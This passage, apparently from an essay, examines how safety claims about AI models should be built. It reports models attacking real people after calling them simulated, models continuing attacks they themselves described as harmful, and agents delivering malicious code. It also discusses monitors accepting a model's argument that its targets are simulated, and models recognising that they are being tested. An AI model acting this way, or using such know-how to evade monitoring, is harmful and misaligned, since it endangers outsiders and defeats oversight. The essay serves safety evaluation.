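That would be more reassuring if models applied the idea only to actual simulations. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often reached this conclusion from evidence that didn't support it, and that when its arguments were clearly invalid, they always supported carrying on. A model that can mistake real people for characters in an exercise may behave the same way in real use as it does in a simulation. The researchers therefore advise testers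 to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said its surroundings aren't real.

The opposite problem affects good results. Mythos 5 attempted the attack in 60 percent of AISI's simulated runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1 percent or less, and one of them, Opus 5.5, never did. But the later models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests.

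A test record with no failures can be much weaker evidence than it appears if the model recognised that it was being tested. By the rule of three, 500 independent runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.6 percent on the failure rate. If the model recognised the test in 450 of those runs, only the other 50 show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, and the upper bound for that case is 6 percent. The 6 percent figure also assumes that the model mentions its suspicions whenever it has them.

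Asking the model what it would do may not avoid the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July attack in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet with all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

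Six of the seven models in this experiment often continued an attack even though they described it as harmful when asked. Their answers often didn't match their behaviour on the same task, so a claim about what a model does can't rest on its answers to questions, including those on a personality questionnaire.

### What a claim should contain

Readers can judge a claim about a model's safety only if the claim specifies what the testers counted and under what conditions. The table gives both for AISI's September test of Astra.

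| Part of the claim | AISI's simulated test |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Trying to deliver malicious code to a software project outside the exercise |
| Context distribution | 100 invented hacking exercises, equally weighted, written to draw out the behaviour |
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra before release, at maximum reasoning effort, with cyber classifiers off |
| Runs per context | 5, with up to 200 turns each |
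| Rate and 95% interval | 29.2%; 21% to 39% if only whole exercises count as independent |
| Severity | The last of five stages; the first two affect nobody outside the exercise |
| Worst contexts found | Ten exercises with attacks in 26 of 50 runs |
| Dependence between copies | Unknown, because agents worked alone |
| Recognition of the test | Common: fabricated responses mentioned in 89% of runs when AISI repeated the test |

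A safety claim should include severity because a single failure rate depends on what the tester counts as failure. AISI divided an attack into stages, from gathering information about an outsider to delivering the code. All eight models in the later test often reached the first stage, so a tester who counted that as failure would have found little difference between them. Reporting a rate for each stage is closer to a density distribution because it shows how far the runs went.

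The worst context found adds information to the interval, which covers only chance variation in exercises like the ones AISI wrote. A new kind of exercise could have a rate well outside the interval. Souly and colleagues say they tested a limited number of scenarios and one specific kind of misconduct, and are very unlikely to have found every form of it.

A list of bad contexts can also help testers choose what to test next. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given impossible tasks by mistake, some of AISI's agents in July wrongly believed their task was impossible, and the September exercises all began after long failure. Apparently hopeless tasks are therefore an obvious choice for any further test, including tests unrelated to hacking.

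The number of runs can vary by context. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise. This saves money, but a claim based on such a test should state the stopping rule, because a tester who stopped whenever the results looked good would report rates of unwanted behaviour that were too low.

### Rates and prohibitions

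OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra contain both claims about rates and absolute requirements. OpenAI calls Astra stronger than Sol at staying within its authorised scope in the system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, and cites a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The absolute requirements appear where OpenAI explains why it classed Astra's hacking abilities as critical. It writes that its safeguards "must robustly prevent" malicious people from using the model to attack well-defended systems, and it lists unauthorised action by the model itself as the other danger to cover.

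The comparative claim is easier to test, but it commits OpenAI to very little, because a model can be better than its predecessor and still fail far too often. A developer can also halve a failure rate by doubling the number of harmless tasks in the test, without preventing any attacks.

A prohibition doesn't have this weakness. Under a prohibition, we judge a system by its worst act, as Karin's clients had reason to judge her, and no number of well-behaved runs makes up for a breach. A prohibition also gives people a reason to act at once. When AISI's staff discovered the malicious code in July, they ended every run within about an hour, long before anyone could have estimated a rate.

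However, no test can show that a model will always obey a prohibition. Even if a forbidden act had never occurred in OpenAI's 54,000 simulated tasks, and the tasks were independent, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper bound on its rate at one in 18,000. A prohibition also needs a clear boundary. In July, AISI's agents had no specific instruction against using the internet to influence people, because AISI hadn't previously thought one necessary.

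Developers can enforce a prohibition without relying on the model's conduct. An agent with no internet access can't attack strangers online, however often it would try. AISI has responded to the incident with tighter network controls and monitoring during runs, on the principle that containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing to stay inside. But OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents, so barriers sometimes fail too.

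Rates then help determine how strong the barriers have to be. If a model attempts an attack in 29.2 percent of some set of runs and a monitor stops 99 percent of attempts, an attack gets through in about one run in 340. This calculation is valid only if the monitor catches this model's attempts as reliably as it caught those in its own test. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, it may not, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept the model's argument that its targets are simulated. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents for this reason.

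For minor faults, such as a badly formatted report, a failure rate with an uncertainty interval is enough. For acts as serious as attacking outsiders, it makes more sense to prohibit the act and use rates as evidence of how well the model complies. A developer could promise to withdraw a model after one confirmed attack. Until then, it could report how many independent runs of its hardest known tasks involved no attack, and in how many of those the model recognised that it was being tested.
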